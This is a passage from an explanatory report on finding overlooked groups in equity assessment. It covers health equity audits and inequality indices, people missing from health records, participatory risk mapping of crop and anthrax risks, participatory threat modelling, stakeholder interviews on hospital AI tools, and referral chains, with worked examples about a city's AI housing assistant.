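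An equity impact assessment predicts how a programme will affect different groups. Saynor, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *NHS Health Check Programme*, call it a health equity assessment and place it at the planning stage, whereas an audit examines a programme already running. An assessment might predict that an app for quitting smoking will put off older people, and an audit a year later can show whether it did. Like an equity impact assessment, the rights assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a forecast.

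### Working out the gap

Suppose 10,000 people in the county smoke, and 2,000 of them (20 per cent) have a long-term mental health condition. In one year, 500 smokers set a quit date with the service's help, and 40 of them (8 per cent) come from this group. Dividing 8 by 20 gives a ratio of 0.4, where 1 would mean that the group's share of the service matched its share of the need. The service reaches 2 per cent of the smokers in this group and nearly 6 per cent of the others.

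The result depends heavily on how the auditor measures need. If people with these conditions are much more likely than average to smoke, they might make up 20 per cent of smokers but only 8 per cent of adults. If they also accounted for 8 per cent of quit dates, an auditor who compared that share with their share of adults would get a ratio of 1 and conclude that the service was fair.

When groups have a natural order, such as areas from most to least deprived, auditors can summarise the pattern across all of them with the slope index of inequality, whereas a ratio describes one group at a time. They rank the population on a scale from 0 (most disadvantaged) to 1 (most advantaged) and place each group at the midpoint of its range. Then they fit a line or curve through the groups' results, giving larger groups more weight. The slope index is the predicted result at 1 minus the predicted result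 at 0. WHO's *Chapter 21. Complex summary measures of health inequality* includes a worked example from Indonesia on births attended by a trained health worker.

| Mother's education | Share of births | Midpoint on the scale | Births with a trained health worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.006 | 43.0% |
| Primary | 24.5% | 0.134 | 81.5% |
| Secondary or higher | 74.4% | 0.628 | 95.6% |

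The curve predicts 71.3 per cent at the bottom of the scale and 98.8 per cent at the top, so the slope index is 27.5 percentage points. Subtracting the lowest figure in the table from the highest would give 52.6 points, but that difference depends on only 111 births to mothers with no education, out of more than 10,000 births.

The relative index of inequality expresses the same gap as a proportion. WHO divides the top prediction by the bottom one and gets 1.4. *Measuring health inequalities*, a guide from Scotland's public health observatory (ScotPHO), describes another version that divides the slope index by the population average, which gives 0.3 for the Indonesian births. Readers need to know which version an audit used, because a value of 1 means perfect equality in WHO's version and a very large gap in the other. Neither index works for groups without a natural order, such as ethnic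 groups, so auditors have to compare those one by one.

Low, Unsworth and colleagues (2007), in *Avoiding the danger that stop smoking services may exacerbate health inequalities*, show what can go wrong without a measure of need. The government set targets for stop-smoking services only for the total number of quitters. But smokers from poorer areas are less likely to succeed in quitting, so a service can raise its total by taking on better-off clients. Even if rich and poor smokers use the service at the same rate, the service will widen the gap in smoking between them.

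In Derwentside, in the north-east of England, the number of people quitting through the stop-smoking service rose from 246 in 2001/02 to 671 in 2004/05, and quitting shifted towards deprived areas. But the gap in smoking rates between the most deprived and most affluent areas was 71 per cent of the average rate. The gap in quitting rates per adult, measured in the same way, was smaller. Deprived areas therefore still had fewer quitters relative to their number of smokers, and Low and colleagues concluded that the service continued to make the inequality in smoking worse.

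### What the audits found and what they changed

van Daalen, Davey and colleagues (2021), in *Health equity audits*, looked for audits that had completed the cycle. Their search produced 596 records, and only three audits qualified, all from England. Another 56 reports described a single cycle. Some teams may have measured again without publishing the results, but van Daalen and colleagues think most unpublished audits also stopped after one cycle. They suggest that staff leave, priorities change, and organisations worry that an unflattering audit could damage their reputation or invite a lawsuit under equality law.

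All three audits reported that some inequalities had shrunk. Van Daalen and colleagues judged the risk of bias in this evidence to be moderate to serious, mainly because other changes at the same time could have affected the results. For instance, two of the three audits were about stopping smoking, and England banned smoking in indoor public places in July 2007.

Only the audit in Tower Hamlets, a poor part of east London, had a comparison area. *Health equity audits in general practice*, by Badrick, Hull and colleagues, describes how their project gave each general practice there two reports on its treatment of heart disease, diabetes and chronic lung disease, broken down by age, gender and ethnic group. In the first year, a doctor and specialist nurses focused their visits on the ten practices with the most evidence of inequality.

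Care improved in Tower Hamlets between 2007 and 2010, but it also improved in the neighbouring areas. The share of heart patients who met the cholesterol target rose by 3 percentage points in Tower Hamlets and by 9 in the neighbouring areas, where it had started lower. Among people with diabetes, the shares who met the blood pressure and blood sugar targets each rose by about 2 points more in Tower Hamlets than in the neighbouring areas.

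Some gaps between groups closed, while others persisted or widened. In 2007, diabetic patients aged 85 and over were less likely than those aged 65 to 74 to have their blood pressure under control, but by 2010 that difference had gone. In both years, women with heart disease had half the odds of reaching the cholesterol target that men had. Black patients with diabetes were about as likely as White patients to have their blood pressure under control in 2007, but by 2010 their odds were 30 per cent lower than those of White patients. Ethnic differences in blood pressure also grew in the neighbouring areas, so the audit probably didn't cause this change.

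South Asian heart patients were already more likely than White patients to reach the cholesterol target, and their lead grew, with the odds ratio rising from 1.9 to 2.4. If 45 per cent of White patients had reached the target in both years, the share of South Asian patients reaching it would have risen from 61 to 66 per cent. Van Daalen and colleagues list this result among the inequalities that widened, which is easy to misread as South Asian patients falling further behind. An auditor who assumed that a widening gap always hurts the minority would send extra help to the wrong people.

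Badrick and colleagues report that ethnic differences like this often surprised the clinicians, so the clinicians learned something new from the audit. But it's much less clear that the audit changed anything, and Badrick and colleagues say they cannot attribute the changes to the audits.

Auditors in Lewisham, south London, examined the stop-smoking service for 2000 to 2005 and again for 2007 to 2012. By the second audit, more smokers from ethnic minorities and deprived areas were using it. Some groups still used it less than expected from their smoking rates, including younger smokers, older women, Black African smokers, and Indian, Chinese and white Irish men.

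The white Irish men are the most interesting of these, because an audit with Tower Hamlets' categories could not have found them. Badrick and colleagues had combined British, Irish and other White patients into one group, and Bangladeshi, Pakistani, Indian and Sri Lankan patients into another. Larger groups give steadier figures but can hide a problem that affects only some of their members. The Lewisham audit could still count as an example of catching an omission if the service's earlier plans had overlooked white Irish men, but van Daalen and colleagues don't describe those plans.

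County Durham audited its stop-smoking service in 2007, 2014 and 2018. The relative index of inequality rose each time, which was good news because it meant that people in deprived areas were using the service and quitting at increasingly higher rates than people in affluent areas. The comparison with 2007 is shaky because those figures came from five separate local reports. The number of records fell from 23,350 over 27 months in the 2014 audit to 9,240 over 24 months in the 2018 audit. If that reflects lower use of the service, it may have become fairer while helping fewer people.

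Van Daalen and colleagues recommend that health services keep using audits, because they found no evidence of harm and there is a sensible reason to expect a benefit. That seems right when the records already exist, but the argument supports finishing audits more than starting new ones.

The evidence is much stronger for a related method called audit and feedback, in which someone measures how well health professionals follow guidelines and shows them the results. A review of 140 randomised trials found that this produces small but important improvements. However, the trials provide little evidence about equity. Ladak, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring equity in audit and feedback trials*, analysed 271 randomised trials published up to 2020. They classed 44 per cent as not equity-oriented. Another 35 per cent were equity-informed, meaning the researchers used factors such as age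 or income in their analysis, and 21 per cent were equity-focused, meaning they explicitly aimed to understand or reduce an inequity.

Only 49 of the 271 trials broke down their outcomes by any such factor, and only three built equity into the feedback. In one of the three, from 1998, hospitals learned how often they gave heart attack patients the recommended drugs, broken down by age and sex. So although feedback improves care on average, there is almost no trial evidence on whether breaking it down by group helps the groups that were doing worst. Ladak and colleagues also cite evidence that putting guidelines into practice can help healthier and richer patients most, which would widen the gap even as average care improved.

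### People missing from the records

Suppose 400 homeless people in a city are eligible for a health check, but only 100 of them are on a doctor's list. If 50 of those attend, the audit will show an attendance rate of 50 per cent, which may be the same as everyone else's. The true rate is 12.5 per cent, but the auditor divides by the 100 people on the list instead of all 400 who are eligible.

Doctors' surgeries turn some of these people away. NHS policy entitles everyone living in England to register with a local practice, even without proof of identity or a home address. In 2019 and 2021 the charity Friends, Families and Travellers asked 150 practices to register an invented patient who had neither. *Unlawfully denying patients general practice access should be considered a ‘never event’* reports that 98 refused. Official inspectors had missed the problem and had given "good" or "outstanding"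 ratings for supporting vulnerable people to practices that refused.

Hospital data have a similar gap. For *Peer advocacy and access to hospital care for people who are homeless*, researchers recruited 311 homeless people in London and looked for their hospital records from the year before and the year after they joined the study. They found no records for 82 people. Some of the 82 may not have needed a hospital, and others may have had records that the researchers failed to match. They found records for 84 per cent of those who had a peer advocate to help them get care and 63 per cent of those who didn't, so the data were more likely to miss people with less support.

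Even when someone is on the register, their record may lack the information an auditor needs. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* reports that 83 per cent of people in English primary care have a recorded ethnicity, or 94 per cent when hospital records are added. The rest tend to be younger, male and healthier, probably because such people seldom see a doctor. Country of birth is recorded far less often, for less than 4 per cent of patients in the large database studied in *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*. With those records, an auditor could compare most ethnic groups but would learn almost nothing about migrants.

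Sometimes data on a group's need exist, but the service's own data are inadequate. The 2021 census was the first to give Roma their own ethnic category, separate from the combined one for Gypsies and Travellers. But Understanding Patient Data (2025) describes the NHS's data on patients' cultural identity as dated, despite a 2014 recommendation to improve them. An auditor may therefore know how many Roma people live in a town but be unable to find out how many attended screening.

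Health officials have long known about these gaps. The National Inclusion Health Board concluded that the needs of some of the most vulnerable people, including homeless people, sex workers and vulnerable migrants, were invisible to those who plan and buy health services. CF and Pathway's *The unseen struggle* (2024) still called such groups "invisible" in health data.

Saynor and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their guidance, but their list of characteristics for an audit may make it worse. They class age, race, disability, socioeconomic status and several others as essential, but homelessness, sex work, undocumented migration, and being a Gypsy or Traveller as only desirable. The distinction is understandable because data on these groups are hard to get, but auditors who are short of time will probably skip the people most likely to be missing from the register.

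A health equity audit is good at revealing that nobody has measured how a known group fares, but poor at identifying groups that nobody has thought of. To find people missing from a service's records, an auditor needs a source independent of the service, such as a street count or a tester who poses as a patient and asks to register.

### Reporting AI test results by subgroup

In AI, the closest counterpart to an equity audit is reporting test results by subgroup, improving the worst ones and testing again. OpenAI came close to this with its mania and psychosis tests of GPT-5. But subgroup results don't show who needs the system, so they are only part of an equity profile.

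In the firm's test of the city's housing assistant, Somali forms made up 5 per cent of the total but accounted for 34 per cent of the errors, a ratio of nearly 7. A high ratio is bad here because errors are a harm. If the firm cut the error rate for Somali forms from 40 per cent to 4 per cent, the same as for everyone else, a report by subgroup would no longer show any gap.

Suppose also that 2,000 households in the city are entitled to the benefit, including 200 Somali-speaking households, and that only entitled households applied.

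| | Majority-language households | Somali-speaking households |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to the benefit | 1,800 | 200 |
| Applied | 950 | 50 |
| Assistant got the form right | 912 | 48 |
| Correct forms as a share of applicants | 96% | 96% |
| Correct forms as a share of those entitled | 51% | 24% |

The assistant still serves Somali-speaking families less than half as well when measured against need. The entire remaining gap comes from families who never applied. The city would need to estimate how many entitled households speak each language, perhaps using the census and an income survey. The firm can't get this from the assistant's logs, which cover only people who used it.

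Need is harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot because people use it for so many things, so a lab would have to define it for one use at a time. For medical questions, it might estimate how many people in each language group are ill and can't easily see a doctor. For harms, the right denominator is everyone exposed to the system, including people who never use it. If a bank uses a model to flag suspected fraud, for example, an audit should compare a subgroup's share of the false alarms with its share of the bank's customers.

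Results for small subgroups are hard to interpret in both fields. A sample practice report from Tower Hamlets covered 290 heart patients, of whom about seven were Black, and doctors found figures at this level hard to interpret. If the housing assistant gets 4 per cent of forms wrong, Somali ones included, a test of only five Somali forms will show an error rate of 20 per cent or more almost a fifth of the time, because one error is enough. AI testers can enlarge the sample by writing another 200 Somali forms, while doctors are limited to the patients they have.

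Testers also have to choose subgroups before they can report results for them, unless they use the statistical methods discussed later, which look for unlabeled subgroups. If the firm sorts forms only by language, it won't notice that the assistant fails grandparents whose grandchildren type for them.

Saynor and colleagues advise auditors to decide how to measure progress as soon as they agree on their recommendations. For the city, that would mean choosing now which estimate of entitled households to use next year, before anyone knows which one will make the assistant look better.

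## Participatory risk mapping

An equity audit can count only the harms an auditor has thought of, and the people at risk may worry about others. *Contested narratives of pastoral vulnerability and risk in Ethiopia’s Afar region* describes herders who worried much less about drought than about violent conflict and government development projects, so an aid agency that asked them only about drought would have missed their main concerns.

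In participatory risk mapping, people list the risks they face and rank them. Researchers then combine the answers into a score for each risk.

### Ranking risks and drawing them

Smith, Barrett and Box (2000) introduced the method in *Participatory risk mapping for targeting research and assistance* and tried it with herders in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya. The risks the herders named varied considerably with gender, wealth and main occupation, even though the herders looked like a uniform group.

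For *Variability in Cross‐Domain Risk Perception among Smallholder Farmers in Mali by Gender*, Cullen, Anderson and colleagues (2018) asked separate groups of men and women open-ended questions about risks. About half of the men's groups and half of the women's groups named food and water, but men and women differed in how often they named animal disease and livestock prices. Men grazed and sold the animals, while women obtained and prepared the food. Most other risks came up in only a few groups.

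Neighbours can give different answers because they differ in their exposure to a risk, their perception of it, their ability to reduce it beforehand or their ability to cope afterwards, which Barrett, Smith and Box (2001) treat separately in *Not Necessarily In The Same Boat*. Two tenants might be equally likely to get a wrong refusal from the city's housing assistant, but one ranks it last because she has savings, while the other ranks it first because she would lose her flat. A low rank therefore doesn't show that someone is safe from an error.

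Participatory risk mapping plots each risk on a graph according to how many people named it and how severe they thought it was. Other researchers use "participatory mapping" to mean having people draw on a geographical map. In the first method, tenants might rank wrong refusals above loss of privacy, while in the second they might mark on a street plan the estates where hardly anyone can get online. The ranking is more useful for most AI harms, because harms such as wrong refusals can affect people anywhere.

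### How the scores work

Webber and Hill (2014), in *Using Participatory Risk Mapping (PRM) to Identify and Understand People's Perceptions*, give the formulas. The severity of a risk for one person is

S = 1 + (r − 1)/(n − 1)

where r is the rank she gave the risk and n is the number of risks she listed. Her top risk scores 1 and her last scores 2, so a lower number means a more severe risk. Researchers then average S over everyone who named the risk. Its incidence, I, is the share of all respondents who named it, and the risk index is R = I/S.

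If a tenant lists five worries about the assistant and ranks wrong refusals third, the severity S is 1 + 2/4, or 1.5. If 60 of 100 tenants name wrong refusals and the average S across those 60 is also 1.5, then I is 0.6 and R is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4.

Webber and Hill based r on the order in which people mentioned their problems. *Defining risk* describes a version in which people first list their risks and then rank them. That seems safer, because the first problem that comes to mind may not be the worst.

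The index gives much more weight to how many people name a risk than to how bad they think it is, because S never exceeds 2 and so can at most halve I. Suppose five of the 100 tenants are grandparents whose grandchildren type for them, and all five rank typing mistakes first. Typing mistakes then get an R of 0.05. If 60 other tenants rank slow replies last, slow replies get 0.3, six times as much. The vote on kinds of bias in Singapore's red-teaming exercise had the same drawback. Anyone looking for overlooked groups should therefore check the graph for risks that few people named but that those few ranked at or near the top.

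The severity formula also fails in the common case where someone lists only one risk, because it then divides zero by zero. Webber and Hill's 93 interviewees gave 159 responses about risks to their crops, so if everyone named at least one risk, at least 27 people named only one. Webber and Hill don't explain how they scored those answers. One solution is to set S at 1, since a person's only worry is also her top worry. Another is to leave such people out of the average for S but still count them in I. The choice can change R a lot. If 60 of 100 people name a risk, 30 as their only worry and 30 as the last of several, R is 0.4 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second.

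Cruz, Amaral and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Risk perceptions and adaptive strategies in sociobiodiversity value chains*. They interviewed 53 people who gather pink pepper in north-eastern Brazil, kept the incidence index, and asked them to score each risk's severity from 1 to 5. Excessive rain had an incidence of 0.83 and an average severity of 4.13. A fall in the price of pepper had the maximum severity of 5, but only two people named it.

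Direct scores also deal with an objection from Cullen and colleagues that rankings treat everyone as having the same total amount of worry. A woman who loses sleep over three risks and a man who is mildly annoyed by them can rank them identically. Cullen and colleagues cite a review of mostly American and European research in which women worried more than men about nearly every risk, although both ranked the risks in much the same order.

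In Mali, Cullen and colleagues instead measured how much farmers worried about six risks. Women were more worried about all of them except extreme weather, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for region. A fixed list is better for comparing people, but it can't reveal risks that aren't on it. An open list followed by severity scores, as in Brazil, seems better for finding omissions.

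Even when people can name any risk, their answers depend on the question. Before their interviews, Cruz and colleagues held a workshop with 13 members of a gatherers' association and asked what most threatened their work. The members gave violence against women the highest possible scores for severity and frequency. The published list of risks from the interviews doesn't include it, although 83 per cent of the interviewees were women. This may be because the interviews focused on environmental change, or because some women were reluctant to raise the subject with an interviewer.

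### Baboons and goats in Uganda

Webber and Hill's study is unusual because they also measured the harm. They worked in four villages on the edge of the Budongo Forest in Uganda in 2004 and 2005. Every week in the growing season, the team walked through the fields of 129 farms, measured the damaged crops and identified the animals responsible from tracks, droppings and tooth marks. They scored the measurements with the same formulas, ranking the animals on each farm by the area each had damaged. The risk indices below are the published incidence divided by the published severity.

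| Animal | Farmers who named it | Farms it damaged | Perceived risk index | Measured risk index | Area damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboon | 54% | 37% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 2,060 m² |
| Wild pig | 39% | 29% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1,007 m² |
| Monkeys | 17% | 26% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 212 m² |
| Goat | 7% | 59% | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1,665 m² |

By this measure, farmers overrated the risk from baboons by about half and rated goats at only a tenth of their measured risk. They had good reason to worry about baboons, which destroyed a larger area than any other animal. But goats destroyed the second-largest area and caused 250 of the 689 recorded incidents, compared with 164 for baboons. When farmers talked about crop threats in general, they didn't identify goats as a significant one.

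The farmers' answers probably reflected which losses they felt unable to control more than which were largest. They regarded damage by a goat as its owner's responsibility, and they could tether goats or seek compensation. Nobody compensated them for damage by baboons, which came out of a protected forest.

Both kinds of information are useful. The interviews identified baboons as the farmers' priority, which informed the design of crop protection against them. Webber and Hill warn that if wildlife officials had talked only about goats, farmers might have seen it as an attempt to change the subject. But an assessor with only the interviews would have missed the goats. Tenants who expect every government form to go wrong may likewise not mention the housing assistant's mistakes, so the city would still have to test the assistant.

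### Checking community maps of disease

Researchers have also compared geographical risk maps with other evidence, mostly in studies of animal disease. Anthrax is a good candidate for this kind of mapping because its spores can survive in soil for decades and owners usually know where their herds have been grazing. The location of a carcass can be misleading, since an infected animal may walk a long way before it dies.

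For *Participatory mapping identifies risk areas and environmental predictors of endemic anthrax* (2022), Aminu, Forde and colleagues held ten sessions in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Conservation Area, each with a group of 10 to 13 people. Each group agreed on where livestock were at risk and drew those places on a map. Together, the groups marked 14 areas, covering 8.4 per cent of the land.

The researchers then built a statistical model to distinguish the marked areas from the rest by their soil, slope and distance from water. It scored 0.94, which means it would rate a random point inside the marked areas as riskier than a random point outside them 94 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

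The model was tested on the same drawings it had learned from, so its score supports the herders less strongly than it seems to. The score shows that the marked areas have a recognisable environment, but not that animals catch anthrax there. When Aminu and colleagues tried holding back a quarter of the land for a fairer test, the model became unstable.

The model's details offer some independent support. After the researchers allowed for the similarity of neighbouring points, the marked areas tended to be closer to water, as earlier research on outbreaks would suggest. In the raw figures, they were farther from water. Their soil also contained less organic carbon, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Aminu and colleagues suggest that such soil has sparser grass, so animals graze closer to the ground and swallow more spores.

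In *Integrating indigenous knowledge and ecological modeling to understand anthrax transmission risk*, Dabezies, Zubkova and colleagues (2026) compared community maps with a model that wasn't trained on them. Twelve livestock-owning families in three communities in Mozambique's Limpopo National Park marked where animals had fallen ill or died, among other things, and the researchers classed those places as high risk. The model, trained on confirmed anthrax cases across the border in South Africa's Kruger National Park, predicted where spores were likely to survive.

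| | Share of all land the model rated highly suitable for anthrax | Share of the families' high-risk land the model rated highly suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 48.2% | 25.1% |
| Community 2 | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Community 3 | 57.9% | 7.7% |

In all three communities, the overlap that Dabezies and colleagues call weak was smaller than chance would produce. Had the families marked places at random, about half of their high-risk land in the first community would have fallen in the model's highly suitable areas, and a larger share in the other two.

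Nobody can yet tell whether the model or the families were right, because there are no confirmed anthrax cases on the Mozambican side to check against. The families had marked places where livestock showed signs of any disease, so some of those places may have nothing to do with anthrax. The model's average suitability scores in the three communities ranged from 0.77 to 0.80, and the cut-off for "highly suitable" was 0.8, so a small error could reclassify a lot of land. Dabezies and colleagues treat the two maps as complementary, with the model showing where spores can survive and the families showing where animals might meet them. That is plausible, but if agreement with the model is taken to confirm a community's map, disagreement has to be able to count against it.

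The most convincing test took place in Karamoja, a herding region of north-eastern Uganda. For *Identification of Peste des Petits Ruminants Transmission Hotspots in the Karamoja Subregion*, Nkamwesiga, Coffin-Schmitt and colleagues (2019) asked vets, community animal health workers and leaders of livestock camps to map the risk of a deadly disease of sheep and goats. The researchers used these maps and earlier interviews to choose two hotspots on the Kenyan border, then supported a search for outbreaks across the whole region in 2018. Laboratory tests confirmed three outbreaks, and the researchers reported that all three were inside the hotspots.

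The map came before the evidence, so the participants couldn't have adjusted their answers to fit. If the hotspots covered a fifth of the region and outbreaks occurred at random, all three outbreaks would fall inside them less than 1 per cent of the time. But three is a small sample, and one outbreak was in Kamion, a subcounty the researchers hadn't listed when they described the northern hotspot. Officials redrew district boundaries during the project, which may explain why. The team also took its baseline blood samples only in the hotspots, which may have made herders there quicker to report sick animals.

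### Missing risks and missing people

All of these exercises can reveal risks that an assessor has overlooked, but they can reveal overlooked people only if the invitations reach those people or a participant happens to mention them.

Participatory risk mapping depends heavily on who is invited, as Webber and Hill's sampling rules show. In each village, they marked out a strip of land next to the forest, one kilometre by half a kilometre, and invited every farmer in it to take part. They then asked to interview the adult they met most often in each farm's fields. Some farmers were seldom there, so they completed only 93 interviews across 129 farms in the first round.

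A big advantage of inviting everyone in an area is that people are included even if nobody thought of their group. More than half of the participants came from the West Nile region and northern Uganda, which many people had left for work or to escape unrest. Only 4 per cent were native Banyoro. If the researchers had asked established families whom to invite, they might well have met fewer migrants.

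But the rules excluded anyone without a farm in the strip, such as a labourer paid to guard someone else's maize. They also excluded the second adult on each farm, who might have ranked the risks differently. Interviewing more farmers under the same rules would have made the scores more precise, but it would still have left out the labourers.

Aminu and colleagues recruited participants through officials and animal health workers. This is a sensible way to find people who know about anthrax, but it was unlikely to reach herders who avoid officials. In Mozambique, the twelve families all owned livestock and came from communities with 317 families in total. A family that owns no cattle but buys meat from a neighbour could also be at risk, since people can catch anthrax from infected carcasses.

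Cruz and colleagues found people outside the gatherers' association by asking each interviewee to name others, a technique covered in the next section. About half of the people they interviewed had never belonged to an association. Even a very thorough workshop could have left these people out if it had been for members only.

The city faces the same choice about whom to invite. Its list of past applicants would again miss anyone who gave up before applying. Inviting every tenth household in the poorer districts should reach some of these people, provided the invitation is in a language they read.

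### Threat modelling with the people at risk

The closest counterpart in digital security is participatory threat modelling, in which people describe the threats they face and what would protect them, usually in a workshop. Security experts normally identify the threats and protections themselves, based on their own idea of the user, whereas a participatory model can start from something that has happened to a participant.

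Slupska, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You*, held five workshops with 32 migrant domestic workers in the UK. Earlier security researchers had often ignored such workers, or treated them as bystanders or even as a threat to the household. The workers named government surveillance first, followed by scams and harassment, and then monitoring by employers. A camera maker that included domestic workers in its risk assessment would probably have started with monitoring by employers, which is a real threat but not the one the workers put first.

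Interviews can produce a similar threat model. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK about smart-home devices that use AI. Their threat model includes the agencies that place workers in homes, because agency arrangements left workers less able to negotiate their privacy. A manufacturer that considered only the householder and the worker would miss the agency's role.

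He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!*, held six workshops with 33 young women living alone in China. The women described three kinds of threat:

- delivery drivers and other service workers who could get into their homes;
- online harassment and scams, including extortion with deepfakes, which are fake images or videos made with AI;
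- surveillance by hidden cameras, companies and the state.

Western research on smart homes has often focused on the man who lives in the house and controls the devices. For a woman living alone, the danger is more likely to come from someone at the door. A lock company that had added abusive partners to its threat model could therefore still leave her out. Some women living alone used cameras and other devices as "digital guardians", which created new risks to their privacy.

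The workshops revealed risks in some detail, but He and colleagues had chosen the women, and partly the subject, in advance. An earlier study of social media posts by women living alone had left the role of deepfakes underexplored, and the researchers planned from the start to discuss smart homes. They acknowledge that their method can prime participants, so participants' mentions of these topics are weaker evidence than answers to an entirely open question would be.

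The women did mention one group who weren't taking part, saying that extortionists might send deepfakes to their parents. A parent who has never used an image generator, and doesn't know how convincing its output can be, could believe the pictures are real and pay to protect their daughter. If a lab's risk assessment for an image generator listed the people in the pictures but not the relatives who receive them, this would be a good lead. Someone would still have to confirm the risk to parents, for instance with police records of such extortion, before counting it as an omission that the mapping caught.

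The workshops in China also didn't start from a developer's risk assessment, so they can't show whether a company would have changed anything. The study by He and colleagues produced a safety guidebook for young women living alone, and recommendations for device makers, social media platforms and policymakers. The guidebook may help, but until someone acts on the recommendations, the women still have to do most of the work of staying safe.

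Recruitment is difficult here too. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with researchers in the field, describes how they reach the communities they study. One reached a community through a friend of a friend who belonged to it and worked in the same field. Another ran security and privacy workshops with teenagers for more than a year before beginning the formal study. A year of workshops can build the trust people need before they describe an embarrassing scam, but it also takes a lot of their time, often unpaid. Recruiting through personal contacts is quicker, but it tends to leave out communities where security researchers have none.

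## Interviews, referrals and bias bounties

Workshops and mapping exercises depend on invitations, and organisers tend to invite people they already know how to find. To reach others, they can interview people in different jobs about who else is at risk, ask each interviewee for more names, or let strangers test the system and pay those who show that it treats some group worse. Each approach has had at least one detailed test. Twitter's bias bounty contest is the most informative, because the company had published its own study of the same software a few months earlier.

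### Interviews at Stanford Health Care

Researchers who check medical AI for bias mostly look at the same few groups. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 papers from 2020 to 2024 that compared an AI system's results between groups of patients. Of these, 66 (90 per cent) used demographic labels, mainly sex (49 papers), race or ethnicity (47) and age (26). Fourteen used socioeconomic labels such as insurance or income, ten used clinical ones such as other illnesses, and four used features of the hospital or its scanners. One paper used handedness, but none used disability or limited English.

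A likely reason is that researchers use whatever labels their data already contain. This can hide problems. In an evaluation cited by Mahamadou and colleagues, a breast cancer screening system cleared by the US regulator was fair across race, ethnicity and age but did worse for some groups defined by their scans or disease.

Stanford University's hospital system, Stanford Health Care, interviews patients, clinicians and developers about AI tools it is considering. The interviews are mainly meant to identify conflicts between these people's values, but one question is whether any patients or clinicians "might be more likely to be harmed than others". Between August 2024 and January 2025, 28 people answered questions about three tools, 20 individually and eight in two patient focus groups.

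The researchers gave the tools made-up names. LabAlert predicts when a patient's next laboratory test will show no change, so that doctors can skip it. HeartRead searches electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a disease that thickens the heart muscle and affects about 1 in 500 people. SendOff predicts which patients are likely to be back in hospital within 30 days, so that staff can help them with the move home. The interviews produced a list of 11 groups.

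| Group | Tool | Who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on blood thinners | LabAlert | A clinician |
| Patients with too few platelets, which help blood to clot | LabAlert | The same clinician |
| Patients having chemotherapy | LabAlert | The same clinician |
| Patients on dialysis | LabAlert | Another clinician |
| Patients with longer or shorter hospital stays | LabAlert | A developer |
| Patients with cancer, heart disease, sepsis and similar conditions | LabAlert | Another developer |
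| Young Black athletes | HeartRead | A developer |
| Patients with limited English | SendOff | A clinician and a patient focus group |
| Patients who are homeless, uninsured or short of money | SendOff | All the stakeholders |
| Patients from outside Stanford, who are scarce in the training data | SendOff | A patient |
| Patients with mental illness, diabetes, weak immune systems or frailty | SendOff | A developer |

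Eight of the 11 groups came from clinicians or developers alone. Seven patients discussed LabAlert or HeartRead, but Mahamadou and colleagues don't credit them with identifying any of the groups for those tools. That isn't surprising, because many of the risks take medical training to see. One clinician explained that a patient who has recently had a bleed may need several more days of tests after going back on blood thinners, even if their blood results are stable. A tool that looks for stable results could advise the doctor to skip those tests.

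People who had helped develop the tools identified four of the groups. Before a company pays for a large consultation, it should probably ask its own engineers the same question, since they may know about a weakness that nobody has asked them to write down.

The patients came from a hospital programme for patients and families who want to work with the staff, so they were probably easier to reach than most. They could still speak up for others, as the patient who raised language barriers did for people who might not understand which medicines to collect from the pharmacy. But no one named disabled people as a group, although frailty and mental illness overlap with disability. The interviews therefore partly repeated the most striking gap in the 73 papers.

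Most entries on the list are worries that nobody had tested. The exception is the last row, where the developer reported that earlier versions of SendOff had performed worse for those patients. The developer already knew about this problem before the interview. Some entries aren't obviously dangers. The developer who brought up length of stay said LabAlert would help long-stay patients most. The clinician who mentioned dialysis thought changeable results might confuse the tool, so staff would keep taking unnecessary blood, as they do now.

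Young Black athletes are the best candidate for a real discovery, because medical knowledge independent of HeartRead supports the concern. Some electrocardiogram patterns that would suggest the heart disease in someone of Northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black football player. To confirm the risk, a tester could run HeartRead on recordings from young Black athletes whose heart scans were normal. If it flagged 5 per cent of them, screening 1,000 young Black athletes would send about 50 healthy people for scans to find the two or so who were ill.

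The risk to patients with limited English would be harder to confirm. Hospitals often print discharge instructions in English, so these patients may take their medicines wrongly and be readmitted for a reason the model doesn't account for. Routine records don't reliably show which patients have limited English, and Mahamadou and colleagues recommend recording interpreter use and preferred language. Until a hospital does so, it can't report SendOff's results for this group.

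None of the 11 groups meets the standard for a caught omission. Mahamadou and colleagues compared their list with papers about other systems, but a proper test would need a dated list of the groups each tool's makers had considered before the interviews. They also don't describe any change to the tools as a result.

### Referral chains

An interviewer who finishes by asking "Who else should I talk to?" has started a referral chain, also called snowballing. Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010), in *StakeNet*, turned this into a procedure for large software projects:

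1. Start with the stakeholders you know, and ask each of them to recommend other people and other roles. Then ask the people they recommend.
2. Draw a network in which each person is a point and each recommendation is an arrow from one person to another.
3. Use the network to rank the stakeholders.

Suppose the city tries this for its housing assistant. The benefits manager names the software firm, the landlords' association and the clerk who used to run the benefits counter. The clerk names the tenants' advice centre, and the centre names a Somali community group. Three referrals are enough to reach a group the manager might never have thought of.

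The simplest way to rank people is to count how many others recommended them. PageRank, an algorithm invented for ranking web pages, gives more weight to recommendations from people whom others have recommended. Betweenness counts how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people. In the city's network, the clerk has only one recommendation but a high betweenness, because every route from city hall to the tenants runs through her.

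A team looking for overlooked groups should use these scores to decide whom to question next, and should be very reluctant to use them to decide whom to drop. The Somali community group received only one recommendation, so a simple count would place it near the bottom. The salience ranking described earlier had the same weakness.

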